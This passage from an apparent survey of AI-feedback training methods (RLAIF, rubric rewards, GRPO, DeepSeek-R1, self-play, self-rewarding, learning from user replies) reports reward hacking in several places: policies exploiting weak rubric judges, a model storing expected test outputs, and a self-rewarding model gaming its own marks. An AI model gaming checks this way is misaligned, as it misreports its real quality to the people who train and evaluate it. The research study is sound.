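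### Better feedback or a better model

An AI judge is often a stronger model than the policy it trains, so its feedback may work mainly because the policy learns from a stronger model. If so, training the policy to copy that model's answers should work just as well. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this with a range of open models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024).

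Open-source projects at the time commonly fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences supplied by GPT-4. The feedback step appeared to help a lot, often adding more than ten percentage points to the model's win rate in an automatic test. Sharma and colleagues skipped that step and fine-tuned models on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. These models matched or beat the ones that had received feedback. When GPT-4 both wrote the starting examples and judged the replies, the feedback added little or nothing. The same was true when Claude filled both roles.

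Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights replies a model could already have written. In their toy example, 100 possible replies are ranked by quality. The teacher's replies are typically around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback can pick out the student's best attempts, but if hardly any of them reach the teacher's level, the student does better by copying the teacher.

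Their test used the same model that had supplied the feedback as the judge, which should have favoured feedback, so the success of plain copying is more striking. But no people evaluated the replies, and a company that already has the strongest model has no better one to copy. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the result to human feedback, since people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A language model, by contrast, may need less computation to write a reply than to compare two, because it has to read both in full to compare them.

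In Lee and colleagues' test on helpful dialogue, the direct RLAIF judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, yet people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. The judge had no extra ability to pass on, so this result doesn't fit the idea that a stronger model explains all of the improvement. At least on this task, a model can apparently recognise better replies among its own more reliably than it can produce them. The most reasonable reading of the two studies is that feedback does improve the model, but that comparisons which start from poor examples exaggerate how much.

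### Where the comparison stands

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent test, with models of 3 billion parameters trained by DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their replies with those of a fine-tuned baseline. On Reddit summaries, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels won 59.2% of the time and one trained on human labels won 60.2%. The gap was much wider on Anthropic's conversations, where AI labels gave a win rate of 49.2%, no improvement over the baseline, and human labels gave 55.7%.

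The human labels behind that result had been partly corrected by a machine. Xu and colleagues believed that many of the original labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on the full set and reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels on conversations and 20% on summaries. Without these corrections, human labels won 51.0% on conversations and 59.4% on summaries. On conversations, therefore, most of the human labels' advantage came from the corrections, and the original labels did little better than GPT-4o's.

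Opinion in the field is still close to Lee and colleagues' conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, finds that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, though it inherits many of RLHF's problems. This seems right for tasks where a typical rater's opinion is a good enough target, but more doubtful where the target is one particular person's opinion. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model given some of a buyer's choices between descriptions predicted the rest correctly 61.6% of the time. That is useful for a rough check but, according to the paper, too low to replace people. The models in these head-to-head tests are also far smaller than current assistants, whose replies are longer and harder to judge, so the tests don't show whether people or AI judges would handle such replies better.

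### Rubrics

A plain request for the better reply leaves the judge to decide what "better" means. A rubric breaks the decision into smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. The simplest reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The letter about the broken boiler might have a rubric with three items. Asking for a repair by a definite date is essential (weight 1.0), a civil tone is important (0.7), and a mention of earlier complaints is optional (0.3). A rude letter that meets the other two criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. The judge can instead read the whole rubric and give one overall score. This worked slightly better in the experiments, but it is harder to see where the score came from.

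Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10, and 34.8% when trained on the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics written by a model worked as well, at 35.9%, if that model had a good reference answer, but the score fell to 32.0% without one. So experts didn't have to write the criteria, but a person or a stronger model had to supply the reference answers. Using a single generic rubric for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

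Rubric training can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for a small training run on following complicated instructions. The number of replies that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average reply became a third shorter. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some problems of content and fact remained. A check with a second judge was inconclusive.

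### What judges get wrong, and how policies exploit it

When one AI judge labels every pair, its mistakes are all biased in the same direction, so a reward model can't average them out the way it averages out much of the noise in human ratings.

The plainest example is position bias. Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair of summaries twice, in both orders. The smallest model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, so order often affected its choice more than the summaries did. The largest model did this in 18% of cases. Averaging the results from the two orders removes most of this bias. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a stricter version in its evaluation, counting a pair as a tie if the judge prefers a different reply when the order is swapped.

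A bias toward longer answers is harder to deal with, because people have it too. Human and AI judges share several such biases, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out, so checking an AI judge against human raters won't reveal them. Developers can tell the judge to value brevity, as Xu and colleagues did in their final tests, or estimate what the result would have been if the answers were equally long, as Lee and colleagues did.

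Judges also tend to favour text that resembles their own. A policy in training can raise its reward by imitating the judge's style, and if the same model then tests the finished policy, it will probably rate it highly. For this reason, Xu and colleagues used Claude to evaluate policies that had learned from GPT models. That helps with measurement but doesn't remove the preference from the training labels. AI judges can also misjudge whether a reply has fixed what the user asked it to fix, which matters more in long conversations than in single replies.

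Rubrics were supposed to make the judge harder to fool. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the team calculated how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge all three panel models rejected.

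With the weak judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both for their rewards and for grading their main tests, which is a reason to treat the size of their gains with some caution.

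The two judges made much the same kinds of errors, but the weak one made them about seven times as often. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims that the reply implied but never made, or passed answers that only matched the general topic. A careful reader would catch most of these errors, but a policy can exploit them by learning which omissions the judge doesn't penalize.

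A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel's usual preference for longer answers can't explain its choice of the original model, whose answers were shorter.

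Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves are the problem. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. It's easy to list the facts that belong in a medical answer, but nobody can list all the ways one could be padded, overconfident or subtly false. A rater who reads the answer may notice such a fault without having thought of it beforehand, which is the best argument here for keeping people involved. But the readers who noticed it in this experiment were AI models without a rubric, so the advantage comes from reading the whole answer and isn't exclusive to humans.

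Using a stronger judge and stopping training earlier both help. To decide when to stop, Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable it makes those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Once it stops shrinking, further increases in reward probably don't reflect better answers. This signal closely followed the panel's scores in all four main runs, and measuring it requires no other judge. They also propose adding more criteria that penalise errors, but didn't test this.

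### Sending only some pairs to people

If AI labels are cheap and usually adequate, developers can reserve human labeling for the pairs that need it. Lee and colleagues simply pooled human and AI labels for summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses human labels to correct for the AI judge's bias, which works better than simple pooling. Developers can also choose carefully which pairs people label.

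*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a router, built at the research institute Ai2, that decides whether a person or GPT-4 should label each pair of responses. The team collected more than 10,000 pairs with labels from both and trained reward models on many different mixtures of the two. They then fitted a formula that predicts how good a mixture will be from the kinds of pair that have human labels in it. The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and produced a better reward model than using human labels for all of them.

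People helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complicated requirements. Miranda suggests that simple pairs don't need a person, while the most complicated may be at least as hard for people as for the model, so the hardest cases may not be the best ones to send to people. However, the test measured reward models on a benchmark, not assistants in use.

Xu and colleagues needed far fewer human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. They then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Labels with strong agreement are usually right, while those with strong disagreement are usually wrong and can be reversed automatically. People label the pairs just short of the strongest disagreement, where the label is doubtful but the reward model isn't reliable enough to correct it. The team then retrains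 the reward model, counting each human label several times, and repeats the process.

On Anthropic's conversations, this raised agreement with the human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%, and people had to label only 6% of the pairs, or roughly 10,000 of 161,000. On summaries, labeling 7% of the pairs was enough to reach 88.0%. The choice of pairs was essential, because the same number of human labels on random pairs made little difference. The human labels were also essential. When the team ran five rounds without any, agreement stayed at around 75%, which suggests that the loop couldn't detect its own mistakes without outside information.

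Policies trained on the resulting labels even did better than those trained entirely on human labels, with win rates of 58.1% versus 55.7% on conversations and 62.3% versus 60.2% on summaries. However, the human labels had been cleaned with a reward model, which probably made them easier for another reward model to match. The win rates also came from an AI judge. The figure of 6% or 7% may not hold for labels that come straight from people, or for work where the judge is wrong more often.

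Both methods also depend on a machine correctly identifying which pairs are difficult. Any router would classify two polite, well-organised letters to a landlord as an easy pair, even if the right choice depends on something only the tenant knows.

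## Training on automatic checks, self-play and self-assigned rewards

A program can check some answers without a judge and give them a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* (2025) credits Tülu 3, which Lambert and others released in 2024, as the first language model tuned with verifiable rewards, to improve its mathematics and instruction following. A program can check compliance with many instructions, such as a limit of 200 words.

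### How GRPO uses the scores

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek developed as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO needs an extra model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict from an unfinished reply how much reward it will eventually earn. This is hard to predict for a long piece of reasoning, since the policy may take back in the tenth paragraph what it wrote in the second. GRPO does without the extra model. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with each other:

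advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative one less so.

Suppose the policy answers a maths question four times and the check gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one of sixteen answers is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.26. A rare success therefore has a large effect, which is useful on problems the model can barely solve.

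Now suppose the policy writes four drafts of the boiler letter, the only check is the word limit, and all four pass with a score of 1. Each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the drafts, even if one is rude and another gets the law wrong. The same thing happens when every answer fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with equal scores contributes nothing to training, however many of its answers were wrong.

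GRPO also limits how much credit a single update can give for changing a reply's probability, and it includes a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. In its long training runs, DeepSeek replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could drift far from where it started. The reward does not have to come from a program, and DeepSeek has also used GRPO with reward models.

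### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the clearest natural experiment on automatic checks. It describes two assistants built on the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with automatic checks alone, but also used example replies and preferences to train R1, the version it intended people to use.

For R1-Zero, the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning. They gave the pretrained model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers, so the reasoning itself was not scored. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. They avoided reward models on the questions they did include because they had seen policies exploit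 such models in long training runs.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, with the policy writing 16 answers to each question. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, though nobody had shown it how to recheck its work. DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining. That is less than half the $500,000 that Lambert gives as the price of a small contract for human preference data.

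The "zero" in the name is slightly misleading, because the pretrained model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks the method worked because this pretraining had already made the model able to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones.

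R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did badly at writing and open-ended questions. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of whether replies follow instructions about format.

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. **Example replies.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of prompts, and the team kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators turned some of the reasoning into a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more of it by imitating their versions, and people checked the results. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained model on these examples.
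2. **Automatic checks.** The model trained with GRPO on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the proportion of its reasoning that was in the right language.
3. **More example replies.** The team went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 correct solutions, sampled from the stage 2 model, and about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and other general work.
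4. **Checks and preferences together.** The last 1,700 steps continued the automatic checks on reasoning problems. General prompts, scored by reward models for helpfulness and safety, came in only for the final 400.

The scores below are percentages. SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, an AI judge compares replies to open-ended requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
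|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Because stages 1 and 3 both start again from the pretrained model, the cleanest comparisons are between stages 1 and 2 and between stages 3 and 4. Stage 2, which used only automatic rewards, raised the mathematics score by 15 points and hardly changed instruction following. On open-ended requests, one score rose by almost 6 points and the other fell by almost 4. Stage 4 brought a small gain in mathematics and very large gains on open-ended requests. The pretrained model learned to follow instructions far better from a few thousand example replies in stage 1 than from ten thousand steps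 of automatic checks in R1-Zero.

The helpfulness preferences in stage 4 of R1's training came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier assistant, rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of replies four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The chosen and rejected replies were of similar length, so the reward model couldn't simply learn to score longer replies higher. People contributed elsewhere in the training, by setting the style of the reasoning and checking examples. R1 is therefore evidence that automatic checks weren't enough and that examples and preferences supplied what was missing, but it is little evidence of whether the preferences had to be human.

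The stage 4 gains also probably overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs with a prompt in ArenaHard's format, so R1 had in effect practised on that test's criteria. Chatbot Arena is a better guide because people there vote between anonymous replies to their own prompts. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking. But that ranking measures only the finished model, so it can't be used to tell which stage was responsible for the result.

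Making the model's output more readable lowered some of its scores. R1-Zero did better than R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%), and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). In a smaller model, the reward for sticking to one language slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted the loss because readers want to follow the reasoning. I think that trade-off is reasonable for a chat assistant but doubtful for a program that only has to find the right answer.

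### Why the preferences came last

DeepSeek added the preference reward only at the very end of training because the policy learned to exploit it. With longer training against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, similarly explains that early reasoning skills are fragile, so training strengthens them with automatic checks before adding the less reliable preference reward.

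*Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) describes a recent trillion-parameter model that skips the later stages and learned its reasoning from automatic checks, without human-annotated data. Simply making the model bigger again tended to produce repetitive, hard-to-read text. Zhou dealt with this by changing the training algorithm and system, and reports that the model came to format and check its own work unprompted and that its reasoning was structured and concise.

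This counts against treating R1 as proof that readability has to come from people. Even in R1, a program that counted words was part of the fix for mixed languages. But Ring-Zero's results are on seven mathematics benchmarks, and writing a proof that is easy to follow is very different from writing a tactful letter to a landlord.

### What users gain and lose

DeepSeek-V3 is a more conventional assistant built on the same pretrained model as R1. R1 was slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 at following instructions about format (83.3% against 86.1%). It did better on SimpleQA (30.1% against 24.9%) but worse on the Chinese version (63.7% against 68.0%). It also did better on FRAMES, which tests answers that draw on long documents (82.5% against 73.3%). The two models aren't independent, since DeepSeek-V3 supplied some of R1's examples and its helpfulness labels, but these results show no sign that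 getting better at mathematics made R1 less useful in general.

Reasoning can help with ordinary requests. When DeepSeek added written-out reasoning to its general examples, it found that the model interpreted requests more precisely, picking up format constraints and working out what users intended. It instructed the model to begin by considering who the user was and what they might need but hadn't said. Training on checks also helped with something users care about in stage 2, when the SimpleQA score rose from 17.8% to 28.2%, though this only returned the model to roughly R1-Zero's level.

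Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, is more likely to get worse. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The model therefore maximizes its reward by always guessing. A check that scored wrong answers −1 and "I don't know" 0 could fix this, because guessing would then raise the average reward only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The SimpleQA scores above don't show whether R1 guesses when it is unsure, because they count correct answers and don't separate confident errors from honest refusals to answer.

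The same arithmetic discourages clarifying questions. A tenant who asks for "a letter about the heating" might want a complaint, a request for a repair or notice that she is withholding rent, and a good assistant may need to ask which. A check for a final answer gives that question a zero. DeepSeek instructed its judge to treat a request for clarification as more helpful than an answer based on assumptions when a prompt was ambiguous, so the preference stage could reward clarifying questions. But almost all of R1's examples were single exchanges, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit the model in longer conversations.

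DeepSeek used the example replies to make the model reason in the first person, because users find that more natural and engaging. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The company warns that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning reflects DeepSeek's engineering and is not evidence of humanlike intelligence. This risk came from trying to please readers, and correctness checks would not have created it.

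### How policies game a check

Flattery doesn't affect an automatic check, but the check covers only what someone thought to test. A model asked to write a sorting function could pass by storing the expected outputs and returning them. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess gets full marks a quarter of the time, and a flawed argument gets full marks if its errors happen to cancel out.

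Good automatic checks take work to build. For more than 7,000 competition problems whose official tests weren't public, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated test cases. The team discarded cases that known correct solutions failed, then selected those that caught known incorrect ones. This quality control for the reward relied on earlier solutions that someone had already marked right or wrong, and no comparable collection exists for tasks like writing condolence letters.

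It isn't clear whether cheating on checks carries over into conversation. *RL creates split personas*, an opinion post with no new experiments, argues that heavily trained models learn to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in a given context. A model could then cheat in coding exercises but behave well in chat. The author is confident in this view but describes it as far from proven. If it is right, a model's good behavior in chat is very weak evidence of how it will behave when asked to make a failing test pass.

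### Tasks that a model sets itself

R1-Zero still depended on questions and answers that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed those as well. Its model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers.

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions, or give different outputs when run twice. It then hides one part, and the solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from a set of examples. When the solver has to write the program, it sees only half the examples and is tested on the other half, which makes it harder to succeed by storing answers.

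The same model plays both roles. As solver, it earns a reward for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns

1 − (the solver's success rate)

unless the solver always succeeds or always fails, when it earns nothing. A puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts is worth 0.875, while one that it gets right seven times is worth 0.125. So the model learns to set itself puzzles that are hard but possible, and these get harder as it improves. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

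A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people, but several models trained on human-collected mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B, a different starting model, gained 3.2 points with this method, compared with 4.5 from training on an existing set of problems. It also occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment" and cited in recommending work on safety.

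This is impressive evidence for Silver and Sutton's position within its field. The model devised its own curriculum, while people wrote the rules of the game and, through pretraining, supplied nearly everything it knew about code. But the loop works because running Python provides a definitive check on every puzzle. To do the same for conversation, a model would have to invent a tenant, write her a letter and then find out from something other than itself whether the letter worked.

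### When a model can judge itself

A model can also judge its own replies, without relying on Python to check them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write replies, judge them, and train on the resulting preferences with DPO. Like Silver and Sutton, they saw human judgment as a limit, and they added that a fixed reward model can't improve along with the model it trains. Over three rounds, the model got better at both following instructions and judging. It finished ahead of Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Those models are old now, and an AI judge decided the ranking, but the result still leaves open how the model improved without receiving any new information.

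The usual answer is that judging can be easier than generating. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. A model answers each question many times and scores its own answers, and the researchers keep the ones it scores highly. The *generation-verification gap* is

accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

A model can judge its own answers and train on the ones it keeps. If 40% of all its answers are right and 55% of the kept ones are, the model can improve from this training because of the 15-point gap. If the gap is zero, its judgments add no information to what its answers already contained.

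Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers per question and score them, then measured the gap in accuracy between the answers it chose and all the answers it wrote. In arithmetic word problems, medium-sized and large models had a gap when they reasoned before scoring, while the smallest generally had none. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one, only the largest models benefited. One with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, so its chosen answers were right about three times as often as its answers overall. For factual trivia, the gap was below 1 point at every size, because checking an answer can't supply a fact the model lacks.

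*The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes the general lesson about facts. It argues that the result comes from facts that the training data cover heavily and reflects one stage in a model's learning, so it doesn't prove that factual questions have no gap. This seems plausible, since people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. A model that has partly learned a fact may be able to do the same, but a model that has never encountered the fact can't recognise it.

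Even where a gap exists, it shrinks over repeated rounds. On the word problems, it fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the model rejected correct answers that were unusual. Part of the smaller models' apparent improvement came only from learning to put the answer in the required format. Across different pairs of models, Song and colleagues found that a given judge contributes less when the generator is stronger, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

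In mathematics, a second way to get a training signal without a judge is to ask the model the same question many times and reward answers that match the most common one, which is right more often than a typical answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures this gap in accuracy and points out that a model can learn from it. R1-Zero, for example, scored 77.9% on the AIME with single answers and 86.7% with the majority answer. However, a model can also earn this reward by making the same mistake every time. The method doesn't work for most conversation because sixteen drafts of a letter to a landlord, for example, will all be different, leaving no most common answer to reward.

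Conversation partly meets Song and colleagues' condition. A model can probably recognise a rambling or needlessly hostile letter more reliably than it can avoid writing one. That would explain why people preferred a policy that Lee and colleagues trained against a copy of itself. The condition fails where the judgment depends on facts the model lacks, such as the landlord being the tenant's uncle, because more rounds of marking can't supply them.

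### Letting a model choose its own reward

An experiment from October 2026 also removed the criteria. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts. Most were about the model itself, such as whether it has feelings, what it thinks about AI risk, or what it would do in a moral dilemma. After each answer, the model had to choose a reward from 0 to 9, which GRPO then used to train it. In half the runs, the request for a reward included a statement that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the model was asked only what reward the answer deserved. The reply containing the number was itself rewarded only for being valid, so training didn't directly push the model to give higher marks.

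Zhong did this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and every run produced a somewhat different model. Some models claimed humanlike feelings, some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one kind expressed loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to game its own marking, announcing "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The starting model had always correctly identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but after training, models from different runs claimed to be anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

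One possible reason for the spread is the way GRPO calculates advantages. The untrained model already rated its own answers highly, choosing 9 in 42 of the 71 cases where it named a single number. Suppose fifteen answers in a group of sixteen get a 9 and the other gets an 8. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives the lower-rated answer an advantage of about −3.9, as large as the boost that a lone correct answer gets in mathematics. With no outside standard, such a small difference in ratings may be due to chance. Training amplifies it, and the changed model then rates the next round of answers, so the runs diverge.

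Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, not a thorough investigation, and didn't test most of the design choices separately. The model is tiny, and questions about its inner life have no agreed answers to constrain it. Many of the trained models also answered yes to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious. A larger model grading its own letters to landlords would presumably stay closer to common sense, because it has learned more of other people's standards for letters.

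## Learning from the reactions of real users

Suppose a model drafts a letter from a tenant to her landlord, who is also her uncle. The model can't learn that they are related by grading its own draft, but the tenant may mention it. If the draft is too stiff, she might reply "softer please, he's family", which is organic feedback that supplies the missing fact.

In other ways, a user gives developers less to work with than a rater does. She has seen only one draft, so her reaction doesn't provide a preference pair, and she gives no score. She may mention her complaint only as part of a new request, or leave without commenting. Developers have to infer what her reaction implies about the draft before they can train on it, and researchers disagree about how reliable those inferences are.

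### What people write back

Much of the research uses WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages by type. About 27.1% opened a conversation and 40.4% made a new request. Another 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, and 4.8% repeated it without any. Only 1.25% expressed praise, about one message for every 21 that retried a request with feedback.

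After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, probably because people who got what they wanted had already left. These retries averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for an opening request.

Other counts are much lower. *WildFeedback*, which built a dataset from WildChat, found feedback in just under 4% of conversations. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that people rarely give feedback. Part of the gap comes from counting messages instead of conversations, since one long, unhappy conversation contributes many messages. The teams probably also defined "feedback" differently. The language models that do the counting also make mistakes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) checked GPT-4o-mini against hand labels for 109 conversations and found that the model caught only 36% of the messages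 that contained feedback.

### Rewriting replies with the user's help

Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They present it as part of the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton proposed. RLHI has two versions.

The first version, user-guided rewrites, uses the retries with feedback. Suppose someone asks how to get into the habit of drawing every day and then asks for some statistics. The model rewrites its earlier reply to meet that request, and the rewrite is marked as better than the original in a preference pair. A language model also reads the user's past conversations and writes a short summary of their tastes, called a persona. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO and has the persona in its prompt, so it can learn that this kind of user likes statistics without learning that everyone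 does.

The other version, user-based rewards, covers requests that users did not follow up on. The model writes 64 replies to each request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst replies form a pair. Users supply the request and the history behind the persona, but they never react to these replies. The reward model predicts their preferences instead, so this half of RLHI is closer to training with an AI judge than its name suggests.

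For their main test, Jin and colleagues set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. The trained models, all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, answered the users' messages in those conversations. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier conversations and compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

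| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites made without feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

User feedback accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. Rewriting replies without reading the user's complaint raised the overall score by 13.8 points, and reading it added another 5.7. When the model also had a persona in its prompt at test time, reading the complaint added 7.6 points (54.9 against 47.3).

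Jin and colleagues used reward models to filter the data, because users' messages include bad prompts, harmful suggestions and feedback that contradicts the original request. They dropped any rewrite that scored lower than the reply it replaced. On the test with real users' messages, the user-guided method gained 23.4 points with this filter and only 2.5 without it. The reward models' scores therefore determined which corrections were used, so the policy never trained on a good correction that they scored too low.

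Variety among users mattered too. The team compared models trained on data from 1,268 people, who had a few conversations each, with models trained on an equal amount of data from 10 people, who had many. The larger group's data produced consistently better models, and the advantage held as the amount of data grew. This suggests that the policy was learning how people in general correct an assistant, because data from 10 people would have been enough to learn their individual tastes.

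There are reasons to be careful with these results. The team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's to avoid training on a competitor's output, so a complaint in the training data may describe a fault that the reply next to it doesn't have. Ten people judged the finished models and preferred them to the starting model 73% to 74% of the time. But they never compared user-guided rewrites with rewrites made without feedback, so the evidence that feedback itself helped comes only from AI judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo gave user-guided rewrites 38.5 and rewrites made without feedback 31.0, but after a correction for length the scores were 35.2 and 34.7. On ArenaHard, which GPT-4 Turbo also judged, they were 51.2 and 50.0.

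In a separate test on reasoning, feedback from simulated users, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the mistake was because human annotators had already marked it, but someone who needs help with a maths problem usually can't find the mistake themselves. On ArenaHard, where there is no particular user to please, user-based rewards led to a score of 64.3 and ordinary rewards to 64.4. Knowing the user seems to help a model serve that user, with little other benefit.

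### Learning from the next message alone

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed mainly at ETH Zurich. A model can often fix a reply once it has the user's complaint, and the method uses this ability without needing rewrites, personas or reward models.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The program now goes back over the model's reply one token at a time and computes each token's probability twice, once as before and once with the user's objection added to the prompt. The training signal for each token is

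advantage = log(probability with the user's next message in view / probability without it)

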